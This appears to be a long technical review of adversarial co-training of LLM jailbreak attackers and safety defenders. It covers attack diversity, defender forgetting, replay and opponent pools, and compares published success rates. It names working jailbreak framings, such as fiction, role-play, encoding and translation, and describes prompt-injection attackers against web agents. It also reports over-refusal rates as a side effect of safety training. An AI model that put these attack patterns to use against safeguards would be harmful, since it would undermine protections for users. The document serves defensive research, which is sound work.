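A standard response to repetitive output is to make the model's wording less predictable. Researchers measure this unpredictability as entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more possible next words. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods of preserving entropy. An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for less predictable wording whenever entropy falls below a set level. On-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO) instead rescales parts of each update to keep entropy roughly level.

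| Method | Final entropy | Attack success | Distance between attacks on the same goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.02 | 83.9% | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 1.60 | 73.4% | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 1.17 | 83.8% | 0.30 |

The last column measures how much the attacks differ in meaning. The bonus increased it slightly but lowered attack success by about ten percentage points. A somewhat larger bonus made the attacker write incoherent text. OPEFO kept entropy stable without making the attacks more varied.

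When the researchers read the attacks, they found that the attacker with no entropy control and the one with OPEFO almost always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the bonus also used documentaries, training courses and consultancy work, but it still relied on a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. An attacker can vary its wording greatly without changing its strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward probably needs to recognise new strategies directly.

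Rewarding variety more directly can also go wrong. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper about attackers trained against fixed targets, describes adding a diversity term to the training objective. With one pair of models, the attacks became more varied and worked better outside the training domain but slightly worse within it. Training collapsed when the term was added to the combination of models and settings that had worked best without it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

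The entropy experiments also trained all three attackers against a fixed target, a frozen GPT-4.1. They show that attackers can narrow their range of attacks when nothing forces them to change, but they don't show whether a learning defender would have prevented this.

### Narrowing during co-training

In an experiment published in November 2026, Tava measured attack diversity during co-training. At each stage, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each test goal. A text encoder turned each attack into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and Tava calculated the average distance between attacks on the same goal. Dividing that average by the untrained attacker's average gives the share of the original diversity that remains.

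After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, the attackers' diversity had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of its initial level in the three runs. Their first-attempt success rate against the original defender had risen from 4% or less to at least 58% in every run.

In two of the three runs, diversity rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level before falling. Tava had decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if the estimate and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 75%, and if the attacker remained effective. No run met this standard after four or eight rounds, but all three met it after twelve.

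However, Tava decided when to stop only after seeing the measurements at update 22, when all three intervals were below 75%. The decision was partly about budget. Stopping at a low reading can exaggerate a decline because the measure fluctuates. In one run, diversity fell to 66% at update 16 and was back at 83% two updates later. The final measurements used new attacks, but essentially the same attackers wrote them, so Tava treats the intervals as nominal. The stopping decision makes the exact size of the decline less certain, but it probably can't explain a loss of more than a third in three separate runs.

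Attack length also affected the result, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to be closer together on this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final figures to 71%, 68% and 72%. All three intervals stayed below 100% but extended above 75%, so the evidence that the attacks became less diverse is stronger than the evidence that they lost at least a quarter of their diversity.

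The runs narrowed differently. At the last update, hypothetical and fictional framings made up 79% of successful attacks in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other families each contributed 17% to 30%. Two attackers with nearly the same diversity score can train a defender on very different mixes of attacks.

The defender may also have put too little pressure on the attacker. The attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to about 40% in the last three, and training does little to move an attacker away from an approach that works. Tava ran no comparison with a frozen defender, so the experiment can't show whether co-training caused the narrowing, slowed it or had no effect.

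### Does a moving defender preserve variety?

Liu and colleagues did make that comparison in Self-RedTeam, where they trained one attacker against a defender that kept learning and another against a fixed defender. The first attacker's prompts were 17.8% more diverse, as measured by similarity in meaning (an earlier version of the paper gave 21.8%). The second attacker became steadily more repetitive, often writing about disinformation campaigns regardless of the request it started from.

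GPT-4o also sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed opponent used one tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas no single tactic made up more than 30% of the co-trained attacker's. This is stronger evidence of strategic variety than a difference in wording would be, although the labels come from a language model.

These results and Tava's can both be true because the baselines are different. Tava compared a co-trained attacker with its own untrained version, while Liu and colleagues compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Suppose an untrained attacker has a diversity score of 100, and training reduces it to 62 against a co-trained defender and to 53 against a fixed one. The co-trained attacker would be 38% less diverse than it was before training, but 17% more diverse than the attacker trained against a fixed defender.

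The systems and measurements differ too:

| | Tava | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Separate attacker and defender | One model in both roles |
| Attacker's main reward | Successful attacks only | Harmful answers and wrongful refusals |
| Extra reward for keeping the original intent | No | Yes |
| Main comparison of attacks | Several attacks on the same goal | Attacks from many different seeds |

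The last row matters because an attacker could look varied across many seeds while always using the same approach for a given request. The reward for keeping the original intent may also help Self-RedTeam, since an attacker that drifts from its seed can end up writing about the same few topics.

Even in Self-RedTeam, training against a defender that keeps changing was not enough by itself to keep attacks diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning that each role does before it writes, the co-trained attacker became the least diverse of all, behind even the one trained against a fixed opponent. Wallace and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-Red. Attackers trained alone were more likely to narrow their range of attacks and did worse against unfamiliar defenders. But in early experiments, attackers co-trained with a single defender often narrowed their range too, which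 is one reason the team added more defenders.

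## Do defenders forget earlier attacks, and does replay prevent it?

When the attacker narrows its range of attacks, the defender trains on a narrower range too. Once a family of attacks stops working, the attacker gets no reward for writing more of them, so they disappear from the training data. Later updates may then undo the defender's resistance to that family. The training curves won't show this, because the attacker no longer uses those attacks.

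Suppose a defender has learned to refuse harmful requests wrapped in role-play, and the attacker has switched to encoded text. The same weights handle both kinds of prompt, so training on one can change the defender's answers to the other. Let *u* be the direction of weight change that most reduces the defender's errors on role-play attacks, and *v* the direction that does the same for encoded ones. A small step of size *η* along *v* changes the role-play error by about

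−*η*(*u* · *v*).

Training against encoding attacks also helps against role-play if the two directions broadly agree, so that *u* · *v* is positive. If *u* · *v* is negative, the directions conflict and every step makes role-play attacks slightly more effective. A few role-play failures in the training data would normally push the weights back, but the data no longer contain any.

Harmless requests in the training mix can make the defender forget role-play attacks faster, because some of these requests will be for ordinary fiction. Once the harmful role-play prompts are gone, training rewards the defender for answering fiction requests and never penalizes it for answering them too readily.

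Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who studied botnet detection, argued that an attacker could exploit forgetting by keeping to one region of possible traffic patterns for a long time, then switching suddenly to another that the classifier had not trained on recently. They illustrated the weakness with a small generative model rather than a defender. The model learned data that fell into several clusters, then forgot one after the researchers removed it from the data. From a different random starting point, the same change made training unstable.

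Waiting for a defender to forget an attack helps only while the defender is still learning. A released chat model usually has fixed weights, so an outsider gains nothing by pausing between attempts. But the model may already have forgotten some attacks during training. Any family of attacks that the training attacker abandoned early could work again on the final checkpoint, and an outsider could use it without waiting.

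### Measuring forgetting

Forgetting means that a defender once stopped an attack and later fails to, so measuring it takes at least two tests of the same attack. Let *a*(*i*, *j*) be the success rate of attacks from stage *j* against the defender saved after stage *i*, which is one cell of a cross-play matrix. For a final defender *T*, the forgetting of attack *j* is

*F*(*j*) = *a*(*T*, *j*) − the lowest *a*(*i*, *j*) among the earlier defenders.

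A positive value means that the final defender resists the attack less well than its own best predecessor did. These made-up rates show why each family needs its own column:

| Defender | Role-play | Encoding | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 5% | 60% | 40% | 35% |
| After stage 2 | 12% | 8% | 40% | 20% |
| After stage 3 | 25% | 10% | 4% | 13% |

The average attack success rate falls at every stage, but role-play attacks succeed five times as often at the end as at the beginning. Forgetting is 20 points for role-play attacks and 2 points for encoding attacks.

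The 2 points could easily be noise, and the formula tends to overstate forgetting because it compares the final defender with the lowest earlier result, which may be low by luck. If an attack's true success rate stays at 10% and developers test five earlier checkpoints with 100 attempts each, the lowest of the five results will be about 6.6% on average, which looks like more than three points of forgetting. Developers can avoid this by using half of the prompts to choose the best earlier checkpoint and the other half to compare it with the final defender.

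They also have to decide what to retest. Stored prompts are easy to rerun and exactly repeatable, but if the defender has trained on them, they measure what it has memorized. A defender might refuse 100 stored role-play prompts and still answer a new one with a different character and setting. Running the old, frozen attacker again produces new prompts in the old style, which is a better test of whether the defender still resists that family of attacks. But the old attacker learned to beat an earlier defender, so to find out whether role-play can still work at all, developers would need to train a new attacker on role-play against the final defender.

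Researchers also use "catastrophic forgetting" for the loss of unrelated skills, such as mathematics or coding. This needs separate tests, because a defender can lose those skills while keeping every old defence. A defender can also score perfectly on *F*(*j*) by refusing everything, so a retest of old attacks must also include harmless requests in the same styles.

### What retests have found

Pahwa and colleagues tested the final guard from their jailbreak game against attackers from 25%, 50% and 100% of the way through training. The attackers succeeded 5.1%, 6.4% and 9.3% of the time, respectively. Because the earlier attackers succeeded less often, the researchers conclude that the guard doesn't forget older tactics while learning newer ones.

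The order alone can't establish that, because all three attackers faced the same guard. Earlier attackers are weaker, so they would probably do worse even against a guard that had forgotten something. If the guard from 25% of training had held the attacker of its own time to a 2% success rate, for example, the final guard's 5.1% against that attacker would be a loss of about three points. A much larger loss is unlikely. Over the whole run, attackers succeeded against the current guard 11% of the time on average, so earlier guards probably didn't do much better than 5.1% against their own opponents.

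A small rise in the average attack success rate can also hide a much larger rise for a rare family of attacks. The attackers could draw on six families, including role-play, encoding and translation. If one family made up 5% of an attacker's prompts and its success rate rose from zero to 50%, the average would rise by only 2.5 points.

The system's design makes forgetting less likely than it would be with a single attacker. Four attackers train in parallel, and every 50 rounds a tournament that favours varied tactics replaces the weakest. Older attack families may therefore never have left the training data. Pahwa and colleagues also report results for the best-rated guard at the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which made them less likely to select a guard that had forgotten a lot.

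The cross-play matrix from their code-security game is stronger evidence against broad forgetting, since earlier attackers did worse against later defenders than against defenders from the same stage of training. A defender could still have lost a few specific skills.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested old jailbreaks directly in *RvB*. Their defender was a guardrail in which GPT-4o-mini read a list of rules and decided whether a prompt could reach a small Qwen model. In each of four rounds, an attacking agent had up to 30 attempts at each harmful goal. GPT-4o-mini then studied the prompts that got through and added more general rules to the list. The researchers tested each later guardrail on the successful prompts from every earlier round. Later guardrails stopped more of the old attacks than earlier ones did, whichever round the attacks came from, and seldom blocked harmless prompts.

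By the formula above, forgetting in this experiment was zero or negative. But no weights changed, so the experiment can't show whether training overwrites old defences. Adding a rule leaves the earlier rules in place, so this kind of guardrail can forget only if new rules contradict old ones or the list becomes too long for the model to apply well. Neither problem appeared within four rounds.

Even though the guardrail kept its old defences, the attacker still found a working prompt for 55% of the goals in the last round, down from 100% at the start. The average number of attempts before a success rose from 1.5 to about 11, and the estimated cost of a round rose from $1.00 to $4.31.

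CHASE's defender became less resistant to translated requests, and its harm score for them on one benchmark ended at more than double the original level. The original model resisted these requests better than later versions did, so this counts as forgetting, even though the resistance didn't come from co-training. The score stayed low, and the four other attack families in the test don't show the same pattern on average. Still, CHASE measured a regression in a defender whose weights changed, which *RvB* could not have done because its defender's weights stayed fixed.

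### How replay works

The usual remedy is replay, which means storing old attacks and mixing them into later training. If old attacks make up a share *s* of each batch, an update changes the error on them by about

−*η*[(1 − *s*)(*u* · *v*) + *s*(*u* · *u*)].

The second term always reduces the error. If *u* and *v* have the same length and conflict mildly, with a cosine of −0.25, replay must make up at least 20% of the batch to stop the old error from rising.

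While the defender still resists every stored attack, *u* is close to zero and replay has little effect. Replay starts to matter when the defender begins to fail on some of those attacks. Group-relative training behaves in much the same way, because a group of answers that all receive the same reward provides no training signal. Once the defender fails on an old attack 2% of the time, about 28% of groups of sixteen answers will include at least one failure it can learn from.

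The simplest store keeps every successful attack and samples from it uniformly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used one in a simulated game between a traffic classifier and an attacker. In the run they describe, a tenth of the classifier's training samples came from the store. The attacker learned to fool the classifier, then suddenly lost that ability. Afterwards the classifier's reward fell to about 0.4, meaning it labelled only about 40% of its samples correctly. The researchers suspected that the way they had initialised the classifier was unstable. The run is therefore weak evidence about the effect of replay, though it does show that a store doesn't guarantee stable training.

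They also trained separate classifiers on real traffic from Locked Shields, an annual cyber-defence exercise, and the results give some idea of how useful old data are. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious connection as more suspicious than a random harmless one.

| Training data | Score on 2017 traffic | Score on 2018 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 only | 0.985 | 0.968 |
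| 2018 only | 0.971 | 0.996 |
| Both years | 0.980 | 0.995 |

Adding the 2017 data closed almost two-thirds of the performance gap on old traffic and reduced performance on new traffic very little. The researchers trained each classifier from scratch, so the gap comes from missing data, not overwritten weights. They couldn't tell whether the traffic had changed because attackers were adapting to defenders.

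Sampling stored prompts uniformly becomes less useful as the store grows. With 10,000 stored prompts and ten replayed per batch, a given prompt comes up once in 1,000 updates on average. Also, if an attacker spent nine-tenths of the run on role-play, about nine-tenths of the replayed prompts will be role-play, including thousands of near-copies. Sampling equally from each attack family would correct the imbalance, provided developers can label the families reliably.

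Storing all network traffic is impractical, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that network defenders keep a small set of characteristic examples and train with A-GEM, which removes from each update the part that would increase the average error on those examples. They didn't test this on a defender.

### Safety Self-Play

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a more selective store into Safety Self-Play, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is (score − 1)/4.

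The system keeps a separate store for each role. When the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack prompt goes into the defender's store. When the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the harmful goal goes into the attacker's store, so that the attacker can try again with a new prompt.

To choose what to replay, the system gives each stored item a priority of

(1 − *r*) + √2 × √(ln *N* / (*n* + 1)),

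where *r* is the item's latest reward, *N* is the number of items in the store, and *n* is how often the system has replayed this one. The first part favours hard cases and the second favours neglected ones. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, a standard way of balancing what already looks useful against what is still uncertain.

At first, how often an item has been replayed matters more than how difficult it is. Each store levelled off at about 80 items, and with *N* = 80 the second part is 2.96 for an item the system has never replayed, 2.09 after one replay and 1.71 after two. The first part can only be 0.75 or 1, because items with a reward of 0.5 or more leave the store. An item never replayed therefore always comes before one replayed once, however harmful the answers were.

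After each replay, the system scores the model's result and removes the item if the reward has reached 0.5. This rule keeps the store small and concentrated on unsolved cases, but it also removes the attacks that could reveal forgetting. For example, if the defender learns to stop a role-play prompt at step 50, the system removes that prompt from the store. If the defender then loses that ability by step 150, the loss will be detected only if the attacker happens to write a similar prompt again.

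An attack can also drop out of replay by luck. If a single new answer decides whether it stays, an attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of dropping out at each replay, and only one in eight such attacks will remain after three. The threshold for removing an attack is also lenient. An answer that scores 3 earns the defender exactly 0.5, so the system treats the attack as solved, even though the researchers' evaluation counts that score as a successful attack.

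Wang and colleagues report that attacks from early in training gradually left the defender's store, which shows that the defender passed a test on each of them once. They say this proves that the defender keeps solving old problems, but they don't report testing it on those prompts again at the end of training.

Their other evidence about forgetting comes from reward curves. Without the store, the attacker's and defender's rewards mirrored each other and swung around 0.5, which the researchers describe as a cycle of catastrophic forgetting. But the two rewards for any exchange add up to 1 by definition, so curves drawn from the same exchanges mirror each other whether or not the model forgets. With the store, both curves trended upwards, which is possible only if they average over different exchanges. Part of the rise may therefore come from which cases the system replayed.

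The ablations, which remove one component at a time, are more informative. The table averages the success rates of six established jailbreak methods that were not used in the training run.

| Defender | Full system | Uniform sampling | No replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 6.5% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
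| Mistral 3, 8 billion | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

Replaying stored items with uniform sampling lowered the average by 0.6 to 1.0 points compared with no replay. The priority rule lowered it by about two more points on three of the models, but by only 0.3 points on Mistral, where uniform sampling did better against three of the six attacks. The Vicuna result is less certain, because the paper gives the full system's rate against one attack as 10.1% in the ablation and 5.1% in the main results. With the lower figure, the full system's average would be 5.7%.

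### MACE's curriculum

Li and Song (2027), in *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning*, take another approach in MACE, which they first released as ACE-Safety in 2025. MACE's attacker searches through sequences of rewriting strategies, and the attacker and defender then train on what the search found. Each round combines attacks from three sources:

- **Current attacks**, which the latest attacker writes against the current defender.
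- **Attacks on the previous defender**, which the latest attacker writes against the version from one round earlier.
- **Surviving attacks**, which come from the previous round's training set and still work after the defender's update.

MACE stores the prompts but not the old answers. During training, the current defender writes a new group of answers to each stored prompt, and a judge scores them. The defender therefore learns from its current behaviour instead of imitating an earlier version of itself.

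As the current defender improves, fewer attacks succeed against it, which leaves less training signal. Attacking the previous, weaker defender produces more successes. The current defender will already stop some of these attacks, so training on them also gives it practice against attacks it recently learned to stop. But the attacks all come from the latest attacker, and if it has stopped using role-play, it probably won't use role-play against the older defender either.

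The surviving attacks keep unsolved problems in the data, but an attack drops out of this group once the new defender stops it, much as it would from the store in Safety Self-Play. A family of attacks that the defender has learned to stop and the attacker no longer uses can thus disappear from all three sources. The selection rule mainly protects against leaving a problem unsolved, although Li and Song's first version called the surviving attacks a "forgetting-resistant" curriculum.

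Removing the attacks on the previous defender raised attack success by 6.0%, and removing the surviving attacks raised it by 5.0%. Li and Song don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. MACE's average attack success rate across its main tests was 8.8%. If the ablations started from about that level, increases in percentage points would bring the rate to 14.8% and 13.8%, worse than the best competing defence's 11.9%, while relative increases would bring it to only 9.3% and 9.2%.

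The increases are probably in percentage points, since the first version of the paper calls them noticeable, and an increase of half a point would hardly be noticeable. The measure is the average of two rates, one from a check for standard refusal phrases and one from GPT-4o's assessment of harm. A harmless answer without a refusal phrase therefore counts as half a success, so some of the increase could come from a change in how the defender words its answers.

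### What replay costs

For every replayed attack, the defender has to generate at least one new answer and the judge has to assess it. If a goal is replayed for the attacker, the attacker also has to write a new attack. Adding 16 replayed prompts to a batch of 64 increases this computation by about a quarter. Keeping the batch at 64 avoids the increase but leaves room for only 48 current prompts. MACE also has to run the previous round's prompts through the updated defender to find which still work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-play takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning but don't give a separate figure for replay.

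Replay can also increase over-refusal, because a store of successful attacks contains only prompts that the defender should refuse. If a batch has 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, adding 16 old attacks reduces the harmless share from 50% to 40%, which makes refusal more likely to be correct when the defender is unsure. Developers could avoid this by also storing harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. Huang and colleagues do something similar when they check new rules, generating three harmless prompts for each harmful one.

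The published figures cover whole systems, so they can't show how much of any over-refusal comes from replay. In the first version of MACE, refusals of safe requests rose by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on a standard test and by 1.5 to 2.3 points on a harder one, depending on the model. Models trained with Safety Self-Play refused 24% to 25% of safe requests on another test, compared with 28% to 30% for ACE-Safety. Wang and colleagues give no refusal rates for the original models or for training without replay. Safety Self-Play trains only on harmful goals, so its main objective does not discourage over-refusal.

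The Qwen model also lost general ability after Safety Self-Play. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 79.5 to 72.6, its score on grade-school mathematics problems from 91.6 to 87.2, and its score on a coding test from 84.8 to 78.0. Replaying old jailbreaks gives a model no practice in mathematics or programming, so it can't be expected to prevent these losses.

### Separating memory from extra practice

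The ablations in both papers suggest that replay makes the final defender harder to attack, but they don't show that it does so by preventing forgetting. Replay also gives the defender harmful prompts that are more numerous, harder on average, and more varied than those the current attacker writes. Any of these differences could lower attack success even if the defender had never forgotten anything.

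The choice of test adds to the problem, because Wang and colleagues tested their defenders against jailbreak methods that weren't used in training. This measures general resistance well, but it doesn't show whether a defender has lost resistance to attacks it had learned to block. If attacks succeed more often without replay, the defender may have forgotten what it learned, or it may have learned less to begin with.

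Comparing two training runs could distinguish these explanations. Both would use the same number of updates and the same share of harmless prompts. One would fill part of each batch with old attacks, including some that the defender already stops, and the other would use extra attacks from the current attacker instead. Developers would save both defenders at regular intervals and test every checkpoint on unseen prompts from the early attack families. If replay prevents forgetting, both defenders should resist the early families equally well at first, and only the one without replay should get worse.

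## Does training against a pool of opponents help?

An opponent pool stores frozen attackers instead of the prompts they wrote. These attackers can write new prompts for goals they have never seen, so the defender can't rely on memorising a fixed list of prompts.

Unlike a stored prompt, a stored attacker can also respond to what the defender does. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained prompt-injection attackers that can plant text at several points during one task and see the defender's tool calls in between. They then froze one attacker, let it make up to three injections per task, and tested it against an untrained defender. It succeeded in 38.8% of cases when it could see the defender's actions and its own earlier attempts, and in 29.6% when it could see neither.

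But a frozen attacker can't learn new kinds of attack, and the defender may learn to stop everything it writes. *CoDeL* notes that each defender update makes part of the attack population useless.

The game with the broad guard shows how a pool can help. A defender that faces only role-play attacks does best with the narrow role-play guard. If one attack in five comes from an older attacker that uses encoding, the narrow guard lets through 20% of attacks and the broad guard 15%, so the defender now gets more reward for learning the broad one. A pool doesn't add to the defender's options, though, so without the broad guard the best the defender can do is still 35%.

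### Fictitious play, halls of fame, response oracles and leagues

Training against a pool of opponents resembles fictitious play, a game theory method George Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, each side chooses the best response to everything the other side has played so far, not just to its last move.

Suppose the two-guard game starts with a role-play attack against the encoding guard, both sides move at once, and each keeps its current choice when two are equally good. The attacker uses role-play for 3 rounds, encoding for 10, role-play for 18 and then encoding for 26. It never stops switching, but does so less and less often, and after 1,000 rounds its overall split is within three percentage points of even. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The theorem doesn't cover the latest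 strategy, and around round 1,000 the attacker still uses one family for more than 100 rounds at a time.

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew brought a similar idea to competitive co-evolution in 1997 with the hall of fame. It saves the best individual from each generation, and new candidates compete against a sample of these as well as current opponents. Robinson's theorem doesn't apply here because evolution finds good responses but not necessarily the best ones.

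Policy-space response oracles, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mix of past opponents more carefully:

1. Test every stored attacker against every stored defender to fill in a cross-play matrix.
2. Solve the matrix as a small game, for example by finding its Nash equilibrium. This gives a mixture of stored attackers and a mixture of stored defenders.
3. Train a new attacker against the defender mixture, and a new defender against the attacker mixture.
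4. Add both to the pool and repeat.

In the game with three guards, suppose the pool starts with role-play attacks and the role-play guard. The attacker's best response to that guard is encoding, so encoding joins the pool. The attacker now relies on encoding, so the defender adds the encoding guard. In the solution to this larger game, the attacker splits evenly between the two attacks and the defender splits evenly between the two guards. The defender's best response to that mix of attacks is the broad guard. Once the broad guard joins, attacks succeed 15% of the time and neither side can do better. Full retraining against the latest opponent never found this guard.

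If both sides find exact best responses and the number of strategies is finite, the procedure must end at an equilibrium, because it stops only when neither side can improve. If each search only comes within *ε* points of the best response, either side might still be able to gain up to *ε* when the procedure stops. Nobody knows how large *ε* is for an attacker that writes English. In the example, if the attacker's training had missed encoding, the procedure would have stopped at the start with a success rate of 10%, even though encoding would have worked 60% of the time. The guarantee also covers only the mixture of stored defenders, not any single checkpoint.

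League training gives pool members different roles. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues used it in 2019 to train AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II. The main agents train against themselves and past members of the league, especially those that still beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and frozen copies of the exploiters join the pool. An exploiter doesn't have to do well against every opponent, so it can specialise in a weakness that a general attacker would miss. No theorem guarantees that a league of neural networks reaches equilibrium.

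### Past checkpoints and parallel populations

A pool of past checkpoints mainly helps with cycling and forgetting, because strategies that the current attacker has abandoned stay in the training data. It does less to counter narrowing. If an attacker has used only fictional framings since the start of training, its last twenty checkpoints won't expose the defender to any other kind of attack.

Training several attackers in parallel addresses narrowing, since each can specialise in a different kind of attack. But if they all drop role-play at about the same time, the defender no longer faces it in training. Developers can guard against this by also keeping earlier versions of the attackers in the pool, as AlphaStar's league did with its players.

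### Training against past attackers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained a defender against a pool of past attackers in a system called ARLAS. The defender is a web-browsing agent that holds a made-up user's private details, and the attacker adds text to web pages to make the agent leak them. The agent faces an attacker drawn at random from all attacker checkpoints so far in each of its training episodes, a method the researchers credit to Rosin and Belew. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of ones the agent has already fixed.

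The researchers then tested agents built on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on AgentDojo, whose tasks and attacks were not part of training:

| Agent | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS, latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| ARLAS, all earlier attackers | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a pool of opponents is critical to robustness. In ARLAS, the pool lowered attack success by an average of 1.2 points over three runs. But SPAG, an existing method they adapted for comparison, did just as well without a pool. This shows that an agent can reach this score without one, but because SPAG uses a different learning algorithm, it doesn't show that a pool would be useless in SPAG.

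The pool looks more useful on unseen tasks from BrowserGym, the training environment. There, the ARLAS agent resisted attackers from every method better than the other agents did, including the version trained without a pool.

The current attacker's success rate against the current agent rose during training, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker kept finding new weaknesses. Uniform sampling may also have contributed, because by the fifteenth iteration only about one in fifteen of the agent's episodes was against the newest attacker.

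ARLAS also falls outside Robinson's theorem because its game isn't zero-sum, although the paper calls it that. Both sides lose a point if the agent fails its task without leaking anything.

Zhang and colleagues gave both roles past opponents. In an ablation with one training run per version, they compared this with giving past opponents to only one role, keeping the overall share of past opponents the same:

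| Who trains against past opponents | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success against the untrained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51.7% | – |
| Defender only | 52.2% | 58.2% |
| Attacker only | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 54.1% | 65.7% |

The differences in safe completion are small enough that another training run could change the ranking. In a larger comparison, attacks succeeded 28.1% of the time against the defender trained without past opponents and 25.8% against the one trained with them. Zhang and colleagues repeated this test three times, but on the same trained models, so the repeats don't show how much results vary between training runs.

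Most of the improvement came from training against fixed attack templates, which alone lowered the attack success rate from 41.3% to 31.0%.

The finished system's rate of 0.2% comes from a further stage, in which the stored attackers challenged stronger "teacher" models and the defender learned to imitate the teachers' safe, successful runs. In a controlled comparison starting from the co-trained defender, imitation data gathered under fixed attacks left attack success at 9.0%, while data gathered under the stored attackers cut it to 0.25%. The stored attackers were clearly more useful than fixed attacks, but the comparison doesn't include data from a single trained attacker, so it's unclear whether having several mattered.

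A pool is also useful for testing. When four of the stored attackers each made two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases, about twenty times the rate for a single attempt.

### A growing history in Core War

Kumar and colleagues studied the effect of history more directly in *Digital Red Queen*, published in January 2026. They used Core War, a game in which short programs share one computer memory and are written to crash each other. Each round runs an evolutionary search for a program that can beat the winners of earlier rounds, using the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and mutate the programs.

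Programs evolved against a single opponent could each handle only about 28% of their human-written rivals, but 294 of these specialists could collectively beat or tie 96%. A developer with a similar collection of specialised defenders would still have to know which one to use for each attack.

They then ran 96 multi-round experiments for each of several history lengths, ranging from only the last winner to the last ten winners. They measured generality as the share of 317 human-written programs that an evolved program could beat or tie without having trained against them. They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among three programs.

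The longest history produced 77% fewer cycles than the shortest. But generality rose over the rounds at every history length, even when each new program had to beat only the latest winner. This may be because evolution started each round from all the previous winners, so old strategies remained available even when they weren't opponents.

These results support training against past opponents to reduce cycling. But Core War is easier than jailbreak defence in one respect, since a program doesn't have to stay helpful to harmless users while it learns to beat its rivals.

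### Several defenders at once

GPT-Red's attackers often narrowed their range of attacks when they trained against a single defender. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders helped, especially defenders robust to different kinds of attack.

Adding more defenders may not be enough to keep an attacker's strategies varied. Suppose fiction works 60% of the time against defender A and 5% against defender B, while translation works 40% of the time against both. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart averages 32.5% with fiction and 40% with translation, so it goes back to using a single strategy, translation. If it can find out which defender it faces, its best strategy is to use fiction against A and translation against B. GPT-Red can find out by testing draft attacks first.

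In one experiment, researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

This is plausible, but attacks can also fail to transfer because one defender is stronger than another. Attacks found against a weak defender would then fail against a strong one, even if the attacker used the same strategy for both. Tailoring is a better explanation when attacks fail to transfer in both directions. Since the defenders were frozen, the experiment also doesn't show whether training against this attacker would have made them more robust.

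### Population, credit and compute in *Peer Pressure*

In Pahwa and colleagues' jailbreak game, the four attackers and four guards face the current members of the other side, so the opponents are a parallel population rather than a pool of past checkpoints.

The method also changes how each model gets credit. An ordinary baseline compares each reward with the average over a batch of different goals, so an attacker can look good just because it got an easy goal. Pahwa and colleagues instead give two attackers the same goal and the same guards, then compare their rewards. If the rewards are 0.76 and 0.29, the better attacker gets a credit of +0.47 and the other −0.47. The researchers compare guards in the same way, on the same prompt.

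They tested several versions on WildGuardTest, a fixed set of 1,725 prompts. The last column gives the share of safe but suspicious-looking requests that the system refused.

| Guard | Attack success | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Single attacker–guard pair | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four independent pairs, guards vote | 6.4% | 3.8% |
| Population, each model compared with its own second attempt | 6.1% | 3.8% |
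| Population, ordinary baseline | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Population, models compared with each other | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Co-training a single pair lowered attack success by 1.0 point. Moving to a population with an ordinary baseline lowered it by another 2.3 points, and comparing models with each other lowered it by another 1.3. Over-refusal hardly changed. About half the prompts are harmless, so the attack success rates for harmful prompts alone are roughly twice as high.

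Training the models together can't account for all of the 2.3-point drop from 8.2% to 5.9%, because four guards from independent pairs achieved most of it by voting, reaching 6.4%. The population's practical advantage is that developers deploy only one of its guards, which takes a quarter of the compute of running four. Some of the gain may also come from selection, since developers choose the highest-rated of the population's four guards, whereas a single pair offers only one.

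The effect of credit assignment is easier to isolate, because the last two versions in the table have the same population and training budget. Over twelve runs, the difference between 5.9% and 4.6% was statistically significant, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.041).

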